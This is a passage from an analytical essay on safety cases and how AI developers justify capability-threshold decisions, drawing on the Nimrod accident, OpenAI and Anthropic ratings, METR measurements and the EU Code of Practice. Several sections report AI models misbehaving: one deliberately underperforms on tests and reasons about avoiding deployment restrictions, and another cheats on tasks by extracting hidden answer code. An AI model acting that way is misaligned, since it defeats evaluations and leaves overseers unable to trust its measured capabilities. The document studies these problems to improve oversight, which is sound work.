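Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem goes deeper than bad management. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe and overlook or explain away the rest. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, by looking for ways it could cause an accident.

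Haddon-Cave's list of faults supports her. He observed that people who wrote safety cases argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe, and that their safety cases became self-fulfilling prophecies. But the Nimrod accident is weaker evidence that her alternative would have worked, because the aircraft's safety case already included a search for hazards. BAE identified and recorded the fatal hazard but failed to assess it, and people who already thought the aircraft was safe rated the hazard tolerable. They could have done the same with a hazard on any other list.

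Her objection seems even stronger for a rule-out claim. Engineers who test a wing carelessly may break it and have to explain why, but when an evaluator tests an AI model carelessly, the model will probably fail the exercises, which is the result its developer wants.

Defenders of safety cases have three main replies:

- *Independent challenge.* Someone other than the author looks for faults. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, so a separate company and a signature are clearly not enough. The reviewer has to read the evidence, have the skill to question it, and be free to refuse. Formal independence may matter less than these conditions. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, notes that Haddon-Cave's own inquiry had no statutory powers, worked on Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of the Ministry's staff, yet it named the people it found incompetent.
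- *Required counter-arguments.* Someone writes the best case against the claim, and the author has to answer it. This helps only if the critic means it. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, found that an assigned devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than a person who really disagreed.
- *Conditions that would defeat the claim.* The author states in advance what finding would make him withdraw it. The developer whose model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises could agree to drop its rule-out claim if any outside team gets the model to solve 20. It would then be harder to explain away such a result.

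*Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) turns the last two replies into a method. The person making the argument lists the reasons to doubt a claim and tries to eliminate each one. A doubt can concern the claim itself (someone has seen the model break into a real network), the evidence (the grading script missed some solutions) or the inference (a model could break in without the skills that the exercises require). Confidence in the claim grows with each doubt eliminated.

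This gives the author a reason to look for bad news, but a count of eliminated doubts can mislead. BAE had closed 60 percent of the Nimrod's hazards, and the one that destroyed XV230 was among the other 40 percent. A regulator should therefore decide which doubts the author must eliminate, whatever the total.

### Whether safety cases work

There is surprisingly little evidence on whether safety cases have prevented accidents in fields other than AI. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for a NASA-sponsored report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. (Assurance cases include safety cases and similar cases for other properties, such as security.) The researchers grouped the results under seven claimed benefits and gave the evidence for and against each. Most of this evidence came from practitioners'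 experience rather than controlled comparisons.

Practitioners' experience is some evidence for the value of safety cases, especially when people in different industries report the same benefits. But these practitioners chose the method and are often paid to use it. A company that writes careful safety cases may also be careful in other ways, so it is hard to tell what prevented an accident.

Accident statistics don't settle the question either, because disasters are rare. Suppose a disaster like Piper Alpha happens once in 20 years on average, and the law then starts to require safety cases. Even if they have no effect at all, the chance of 20 years without a disaster is

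$$e^{-20/20} \approx 37\%$$

It would take about 60 quiet years to bring this down to 5 percent, and by then the industry would have changed in many other ways.

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) found faulty reasoning in real safety cases. Graydon and Holloway (2017), two NASA researchers, reviewed methods for calculating how confident a reader should be in such an argument in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They report that the methods' inventors usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than an experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway found cases in which the methods gave implausible answers. A regulator shouldn't let a developer pass just because a formula assigns 95 percent confidence to its safety case.

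The best-known safety cases are failures because cases that prevent accidents attract no inquiries, so those failures don't show that safety cases in general don't work. But a regulator has no good estimate of how much risk a required argument removes, so a very expensive requirement is hard to justify. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems as only beginning, so there is even less experience with safety cases for those systems.

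### Arguing that a model can't do something

A developer can argue in several ways that a model is safe enough. The simplest is an *inability argument*, the claim that the model couldn't cause a disaster even if nothing restrained it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for an inability argument about hacking, *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*. Several of them worked at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

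The main claim is that the model lacks capabilities that would create an unacceptable risk. The developer supports it by describing how the model could contribute to serious harm (*risk models*), choosing test tasks to represent each risk model (*proxy tasks*), specifying how it will run the tests, and reporting the results. The table applies this structure to the invented model that solved 12 of 40 exercises and adds, for each part, a finding that would defeat it.

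| Part of the argument | The developer's position | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The main danger is that the model helps a beginner break into a company's network. | Criminals get in with convincing emails that the model wrote. |
| Proxy tasks | A model that could do this would solve most of the exercises. | An earlier model with a low score got into a realistic replica of a company's network. |
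| Test settings | The model had standard hacking tools and a full day for each exercise. | Another team gives it better instructions, and it solves 31. |
| Results | The model solved 12 of 40. | The grading script missed files that the model had retrieved. |

The risk models, proxy tasks and test settings closely match the three assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify. Goemans and colleagues offer their template as a proof of concept and do not claim that any particular model is safe. Like Kane's chain, the template spells out the reasoning from test to conclusion.

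An inability argument depends almost entirely on test scores. A platform operator whose fire test turns out to be flawed may still have sprinklers and lifeboats. A developer that relies only on inability has no other safeguard to cite if its test is flawed, so its safety case needs a sound validity argument for every score it uses. This dependence on scores is also why an inability argument suits a rule-out claim better than other safety cases do.

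The developer has to rule out every risk model, so small doubts accumulate, as they do across the links of Kane's chain. If there are five risk models and each has an independent 3 percent chance of being wrongly ruled out, the chance of at least one mistake is about 14 percent. Listing more risk models makes an argument more complete but harder to prove, so a reviewer should be suspicious of a developer that lists only one.

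Inability arguments also stop working once a model gains the capability it lacked, so the institute has sketched other kinds of argument. Irving (2024), its chief scientist, wrote in *Safety Cases at AISI* that nobody yet knew how to write a full safety case for much more advanced models. The institute planned to write incomplete ones and use the gaps to decide what to research.

*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), for example, considers a model that developers train by having copies of it argue against each other. The case rests on four claims: that the model has become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the model won't become much less honest in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. A test might measure debating skill quite well, but inferring honesty from that skill requires an extrapolation that no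 debating score can justify.

### OpenAI's statement of September 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a paper on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. The company had recently paused this training for its most capable models after a security incident. OpenAI now believes that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue reinforcement learning on any advanced model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

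OpenAI attributes the difficulty to the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. The platform operator could list the platform's hazards because people understand how gas burns. A model in training may acquire abilities that nobody listed, so a safety case for the training run has to cover a system that doesn't exist yet. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model.

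Some of the procedures resemble the replies to Leveson. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, a member of another team looks for weaknesses in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and sets out both in a written dissent, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to activate a plan for pausing all affected runs.

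These rules address several faults in the Nimrod safety case. A dissenter who has to estimate the risk can't easily sign without reading, and a rule about new problems might have made someone reopen H73 after the duct ruptured in 2004. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, which loses time and money when a run stops. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed all of them, but that they wouldn't be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also distrusts the reliance on lists of known risks.

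OpenAI resumed the training on October 1, according to CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later METR and another outside research group, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. A safety case could survive such a discovery if OpenAI had claimed only that its systems would stay secure despite some flaws, but outsiders can't judge this without knowing what the case claimed.

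In November OpenAI brought in four outside organizations to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers and that the models have not attempted this during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. Apollo will also examine whether strong tests fail to bring out such behavior, which is much harder to establish because it depends on how well the testers elicit it.

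thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. BAE's customers had no such protection from selective disclosure, though they also didn't read what they had.

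OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slow down releases. The slowdown is some evidence that the requirements are more than paperwork, though a slow process can still lack substance, as the Nimrod's four-year safety case did.

OpenAI later proposed that all developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would rest mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer with an excellent safety case might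 therefore never have to show it, because the model's score could stay below the limit when it should have crossed it.

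## How AI developers justify threshold decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI set their own capability thresholds and attach safeguards to them. Since 2025, both have published reasons for deciding that a model has or hasn't reached a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company doesn't release a model with *High* capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with *Critical* capability needs safeguards even during development.

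The thresholds describe what a model can do in the world and don't mention test scores:

| Threshold | What a model at the threshold can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons |
| OpenAI, High in biology | Meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm |
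| OpenAI, High in cyber | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter to attackers |
| OpenAI, Critical in cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons |
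| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists in developing new chemical or biological weapons |

Every decision therefore depends on an inference from test results to one of these descriptions.

### A precaution for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, mainly filters for dangerous biological requests and better protection against theft of the model, although it had not determined that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to do without them. Opus 4 did clearly better than that model on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. The tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) include trials of how much the model helps people acquire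 a biological weapon, long virology tasks, and attempts to get past the screening of DNA orders.

This argument relies only on ranking the two models. If the old model was some distance below the threshold and the new one is clearly better, the new one may have reached it. Anthropic didn't have to show where the threshold lies on any test.

Under the policy's default rule, Anthropic required the higher standard for any model that had reached a threshold and for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below one. It reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

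Anthropic did not explain how far below a threshold is far enough, or how a score on a virology task translates into help for someone with a science degree and a laboratory. It withheld details of the attacks it considered most likely, to avoid encouraging them. That is a good reason, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the extrapolation.

Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. This was a rule-out claim, which requires more evidence, but the safeguards report justifies it in a footnote, on the grounds that Sonnet 4 had improved more modestly and had not approached the thresholds of concern. A small improvement on a safe model is decent evidence of safety only if the safe model was well below the threshold, and Anthropic had already warned that models would soon be near or past it.

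### High ratings without definitive evidence

In July 2025 OpenAI rated the biological capability of ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks, as High. OpenAI called the rating precautionary because it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The agent did about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, so the scores alone don't explain why OpenAI chose the High rating when it did. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence.

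OpenAI has kept the precaution ever since. It repeated its explanation almost word for word for GPT-5, and in September 2026 it was also treating GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, as High on a precautionary basis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more of the reasoning. It hypothesizes that novices are held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI therefore uses four tests of those subjects and compares the model's score on each with a cutoff based on expert performance. Astra scored above three of the four cutoffs. It remains a hypothesis that a model that can answer such questions can also help a novice, and the laboratory trial of novices didn't settle it.

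OpenAI gave a much fuller argument for its first High rating in cyber, which went to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI examined past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It chose a test and set a cutoff for each skill. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached High.

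OpenAI also lists what the tests miss. For example, its simulated networks lack the active defenses and clutter of real ones, much like the 40 invented hacking exercises. It concludes that passing all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. The claim that passing is necessary is the stronger assumption, because it lets OpenAI clear any model that fails a single test. OpenAI had cleared the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, because it wasn't consistent enough.

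The consistency test was CVE-Bench, on which models attack web applications with real flaws. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three attempts out of 102. The standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points even if the attempts were independent, so chance could easily have produced the gap. The text of the card gives no number for the cutoff. If CVE-Bench decided which of the two models needed safeguards, the decision depended on a very small difference.

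The improvement on the simulated networks was larger, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12. But a scenario counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with only a 5 percent chance per attempt would pass with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$$

This is a sensible way to look for a capability that a patient attacker could exploit, but it measures reliability poorly. The outside testing firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in the firm's own, more realistic set of multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High rating as a conservative posture, which fits both sets of results.

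The same card includes a much shorter argument that GPT-5.3-Codex is below the High threshold in AI self-improvement, which is set at the level of a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI bases this on two tests of research and engineering work, on which the model did not clearly outperform its predecessors. Elsewhere in the card, Apollo Research reports that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI's explanation for ruling out High doesn't address whether the model might also have deliberately underperformed on the two engineering tests.

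### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, 2026, after testing Astra for a few days, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the evidence as preliminary and gives no scores, but the company immediately tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new standard. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

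The additional evidence came partly from benchmarks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data, and found a case in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a well-known one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after the training data ended. Astra still did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In Toulmin's terms, OpenAI identified a rebuttal (the model had memorized the answers) and collected evidence against it.

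The most direct evidence came from trials in which experts had Astra attack real software without their help. It broke into a browser in 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account. Such trials remove most of the need to extrapolate from benchmarks because they use the kind of targets that the threshold describes.

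Some steps in OpenAI's reasoning still need an argument. The threshold refers to "many" well-defended critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels", but OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system in detail and doesn't explain how many systems count as "many". The word "hardened", which the threshold uses for well-defended targets, also needs a definition. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra could find and exploit serious flaws in many targets but did not successfully attack any that were fully hardened. The two companies may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighed Irregular's result against its own.

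Acting on a weak claim let OpenAI impose controls in August, when its evidence might not have supported a public finding that Astra was Critical. It then had the 25 days between the two announcements to collect more.

### Ruling out the level above

The same Astra card rules out Critical capability in biology, meaning the ability to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or to complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction. It also ran three of them on a version of the model without safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide the model's ability. The table gives whichever version's result was better.

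| What the model has to predict | Astra's best result | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the activity of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will mutate (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

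None of the four results reaches its cutoff. This rules out the capability only if a model with that capability would reach at least one cutoff, an assumption OpenAI presents cautiously. It calls the cutoffs preliminary, says three were difficult to set, and based those three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also warns that its evaluations give a lower bound on what a model can do, whereas ruling out a capability requires an upper bound.

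A test that OpenAI was retiring illustrates the difference. Astra had to pick the one protein in each group of five that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. It scored zero. Choosing one protein at random would have been right a fifth of the time, so the score probably reflects how Astra answered more than its ability to identify the right protein.

Anthropic makes a similar claim about CB-2. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and in September it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. For some models, Anthropic can save effort by comparing them with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Such an argument again needs only a ranking, but any mistake in the earlier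 assessment carries over. The ranking must also hold for the dangerous skill in particular, since a model that is weaker overall could still be better at biology.

When Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5 in June, it called the judgment much less clear than for previous models and thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, it relied mostly on experts who tried to get useful help from the model, and only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons. If each had an independent 40 percent chance of bringing out an existing capability, all three would miss it 22 percent of the time. One automated test gave the model a million tokens to work with, which would cost about $50 at a related model's price, while the people it was compared with had two to three hours. More tokens might have raised the model's score.

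The wording of CB-2 has changed as well. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, published by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, reports that the threshold used to focus on helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources and now focuses on whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. But a model could help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace its best member, so evidence that a model is below the new threshold might not have shown that it was below the old one.

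### Why "cannot rule out" is easier to defend, and what it costs

A developer can rule out a capability only by showing that nobody could get dangerous help from the model by any route, with any reasonable tools and effort, but it can say that it is unable to rule the capability out if even one route remains possible. The invented virology score of 57 out of 100 was too imprecise to rule out a true rate of 60 percent, so the developer could stop there, without finding out the true rate or whether 60 percent is dangerous.

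A developer with a worse test can more easily say "cannot rule out", and one with no test at all could say it truthfully, because the phrase describes the evidence and not the model. The phrase is useful only with a rule that requires safeguards when the evidence is inconclusive, as both companies' rules did in these cases. Otherwise, a developer could use it as an excuse for doing nothing.

The safeguards affect many people who mean no harm. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", and at first it limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the monitors may mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Suppose a monitor checks a million harmless tasks and 100 attacks, and stops 1 percent of the harmless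 tasks and 95 percent of the attacks. It would prevent 95 attacks and interrupt 10,000 harmless tasks. That could easily be worthwhile if the attacks are serious and the model can carry them out, but a precautionary rating does not establish whether it can.

A rating applied to every new model no longer distinguishes between them, and nobody has much reason to find out whether it was right. Fourteen months after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still wrote that further laboratory studies might change its High rating in biology.

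Once a company treats all its leading models as High or CB-1, it has to argue only about Critical or CB-2. Safeguards at those levels are more expensive, so the company has more reason to avoid concluding that it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached them. A developer could therefore be precautionary at the lower threshold but find reasons for confidence at the higher one. The biology decisions fit this pattern, though they would look the same if the models really were between the two levels. OpenAI's decision on Astra's cyber capability doesn't fit it, since the company accepted the higher rating and delayed parts of the model's development and release.

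### Three time horizons for one model

A developer's choice of scoring rule can matter as much as its choice of threshold. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the *50 percent time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

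| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 32 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the evaluator discards the four attempts. These rates put the horizon below, above and at 32 hours, respectively. Because long tasks are scarce, a few such decisions can change the estimate substantially.

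If a law imposed duties at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the standard method but not under the other two methods. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the problem to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

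Whether cheating should count as failure depends on the claim. For a company that wants to know whether the model will do its work properly, cheating is failure. For a rule-out claim, counting it as failure is risky, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to refusals. On one of the biology tests, Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions, or 63 percent, below the cutoff of 80 percent. OpenAI also counted 16 refusals as successes, which raised the score to 90 percent.

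Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have a similar spread. Astra scored 55.8 percent as graded and 63.1 percent with refusals counted as successes. SecureBio tested a pre-release version and got 57.8 percent with refusals excluded. Under the invented rule with a threshold of 60, only the 63.1 percent score would trigger the safeguards. A validity argument should therefore specify before the test how refusals and cheating will be handled, as part of the scoring link.

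METR didn't believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. This evidence is reasonable, but relying on the trend assumes that the model isn't an exception to it, which is one of the things a test is meant to check.

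### Judgment or fixed cutoffs

METR's conclusion is an example of holistic judgment, in which experts consider all the evidence rather than relying on a single score. Anthropic has moved in this direction. According to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

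Developers have good reasons not to rely solely on fixed cutoffs. Tests can quickly become obsolete. OpenAI used a set of hacking puzzles and CVE-Bench to rate GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but by September it had retired both because models had become too good at them. If a law had specified those tests and cutoffs, the results would soon have stopped being useful. Fixed cutoffs also leave out evidence that has no score, such as the outside testers' impression that Opus 4 was different in kind. Finally, comparing a score with a cutoff doesn't reveal whether a model memorized an answer, but an expert can often tell by reading the transcript.

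Critics reply that judgment leaves outsiders nothing to check. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but thought the process behind it "is breaking down" and wasn't on track to give the right answer reliably for Opus 5. A reader who knows only that experts weighed the evidence can't tell what result would have changed their minds. If a company also revises the tests and the wording of the threshold between models, nobody can hold it to its earlier standard. Three of the four tests that cleared Astra of Critical biological capability were new, and OpenAI expects to change the methods and cutoffs again.

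The critics' objection is much stronger when developers use judgment to lift an obligation than when they use it to add one. A developer that overrides a low score to impose safeguards bears much of the cost itself and has little reason to do so dishonestly, whereas overriding a high score saves it money and puts the risk on everyone else. A regulator could therefore fix cutoffs in advance, let developers add safeguards freely, and allow them to remove safeguards only if they publish their reasons and what evidence would reverse the decision. OpenAI's cyber tests in February partly fit this approach, since passing all three was enough to trigger the safeguards even though OpenAI didn't consider it proof of High capability.

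Detailed results also let outsiders find mistakes. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex has a table of which models passed each of the 15 network scenarios. The text says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved a scenario called Leaked Token, but the table shows that only GPT-5.2-Codex passed it. The mistake doesn't affect the rating, and anyone with the card can find it in a few minutes. Nobody outside the company can similarly check the "expert assessments" behind the August announcement about Astra.

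## The EU Code of Practice

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own thresholds, but by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, they also promised to justify their decisions to an EU regulator. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission explains that signatories can show they comply with the AI Act by following the Code. It lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the other signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

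Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which covers only models with systemic risk. By the time a signatory puts such a model on the market, it must give a *Model Report* on its tests, risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The chapter doesn't require the signatory to wait for approval, so its rule is weaker than the one for oil platforms. Following the chapter isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in other ways.

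### What counts as a rigorous test

Appendix 3.1 of the chapter requires model evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour". The glossary divides this rigour into three properties, the first three of four that Paskov and colleagues had proposed for EU standards.

| Property | Definition | Some ways to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from flaws of method. | Large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating the test under different conditions, reading records of what the model did |
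| External validity | The results are well enough calibrated to stand in for the model's behavior outside the test. | Documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how diverse it is |
| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results. | Peer review, repetition by independent outsiders, secure release of data and code to the AI Office |

The glossary gives eleven examples of how to show internal validity, and applying them would reveal many of the faults in ordinary benchmarks. A developer that calculated statistical power would have noticed that 100 virology questions were too few to distinguish a score of 57 percent from one of 60 percent.

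The Code gives only three examples for external validity, which is usually the weaker part of a validity argument, and all three are descriptions. The developer whose model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises could follow every example by reporting that its simulated networks have no staff watching them, that real networks do, and that the exercises cover five kinds of network. The AI Office would then know how the test differs from reality but not whether the differences matter. The Code's definition of external validity is more demanding than its examples, and the examples aren't exhaustive, so the AI Office could still ask for a study comparing exercise scores with success against realistic replicas.

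Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to elicit at least as much capability from the model as people who might misuse it could, give it the tools it is likely to have in normal use, and minimize the risk that it deliberately underperforms. Appendix 3.4 adds that evaluators need enough time (at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests) and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with Appendix 3.2, checking for evidence such as flexible limits on how much text a model may generate.

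The AI Office can check some of this itself, because the Model Report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is not many. If the grading script made a mistake in 10 percent of attempts, the chance that five samples would include at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

It would take 29 samples to raise this to 95 percent. The AI Office can ask for more only if it suspects a problem or makes such requests routinely.

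### The reasons for releasing a model

Under Measure 4.1, signatories set *systemic risk tiers*, thresholds defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. A signatory that uses tiers therefore always makes a rule-out claim that its model hasn't reached the next tier. It must also justify how its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation or a poor record with similar assessments.

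Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to include three things:

- a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a description of how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outsiders

The duty to list such conditions is the part of the Code closest to a validity argument, because it makes the developer say in advance what would prove it wrong. For example, the developer with the score of 12 could list an outside team getting the model to solve 20 exercises. But the Code doesn't specify how precise the conditions must be, so the developer could instead list "significant new evidence of cyber capability" and keep disputing whether it had occurred.

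Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. Examples include a listed condition coming true, a change in the model's abilities, a serious incident, and developments that "materially undermine the external validity" of the tests. Suppose researchers find that several models with low exercise scores can break into replicas of company networks. A developer would then have to revisit its argument, even if its own model hasn't changed and nobody has misused it. American states must resubmit a school test when they change the test or its use, whereas the Code also covers changes in what people know about the test.

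If the developer deliberately changes a model on the market, it must finish the update before it releases the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code doesn't say whether the old justification still applies while the developer works on a new one. A model could therefore stay on the market for weeks or months based on a test that its developer no longer trusts.

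### The exemption for models that score no higher

Appendix 2 contains the Code's clearest example of a triggering score. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model* for a given risk, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk, either before or after release. If this holds for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates and doesn't have to publish summaries of the Model Report.

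The purpose is to avoid repeating expensive work. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the chapter, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the two smaller ones, it shouldn't have to start again for them.

A new model has to meet three conditions. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm. Second, its scores on relevant, light-weight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, no known difference between the models, such as in their tools or safeguards, can be likely to make the new one materially more dangerous.

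Measure 7.3 requires the developer to justify how its models fulfill these criteria. The criteria cover some of the inferences behind the exemption much better than others:

| Inference | Does the developer have to defend it? |
|---|---|
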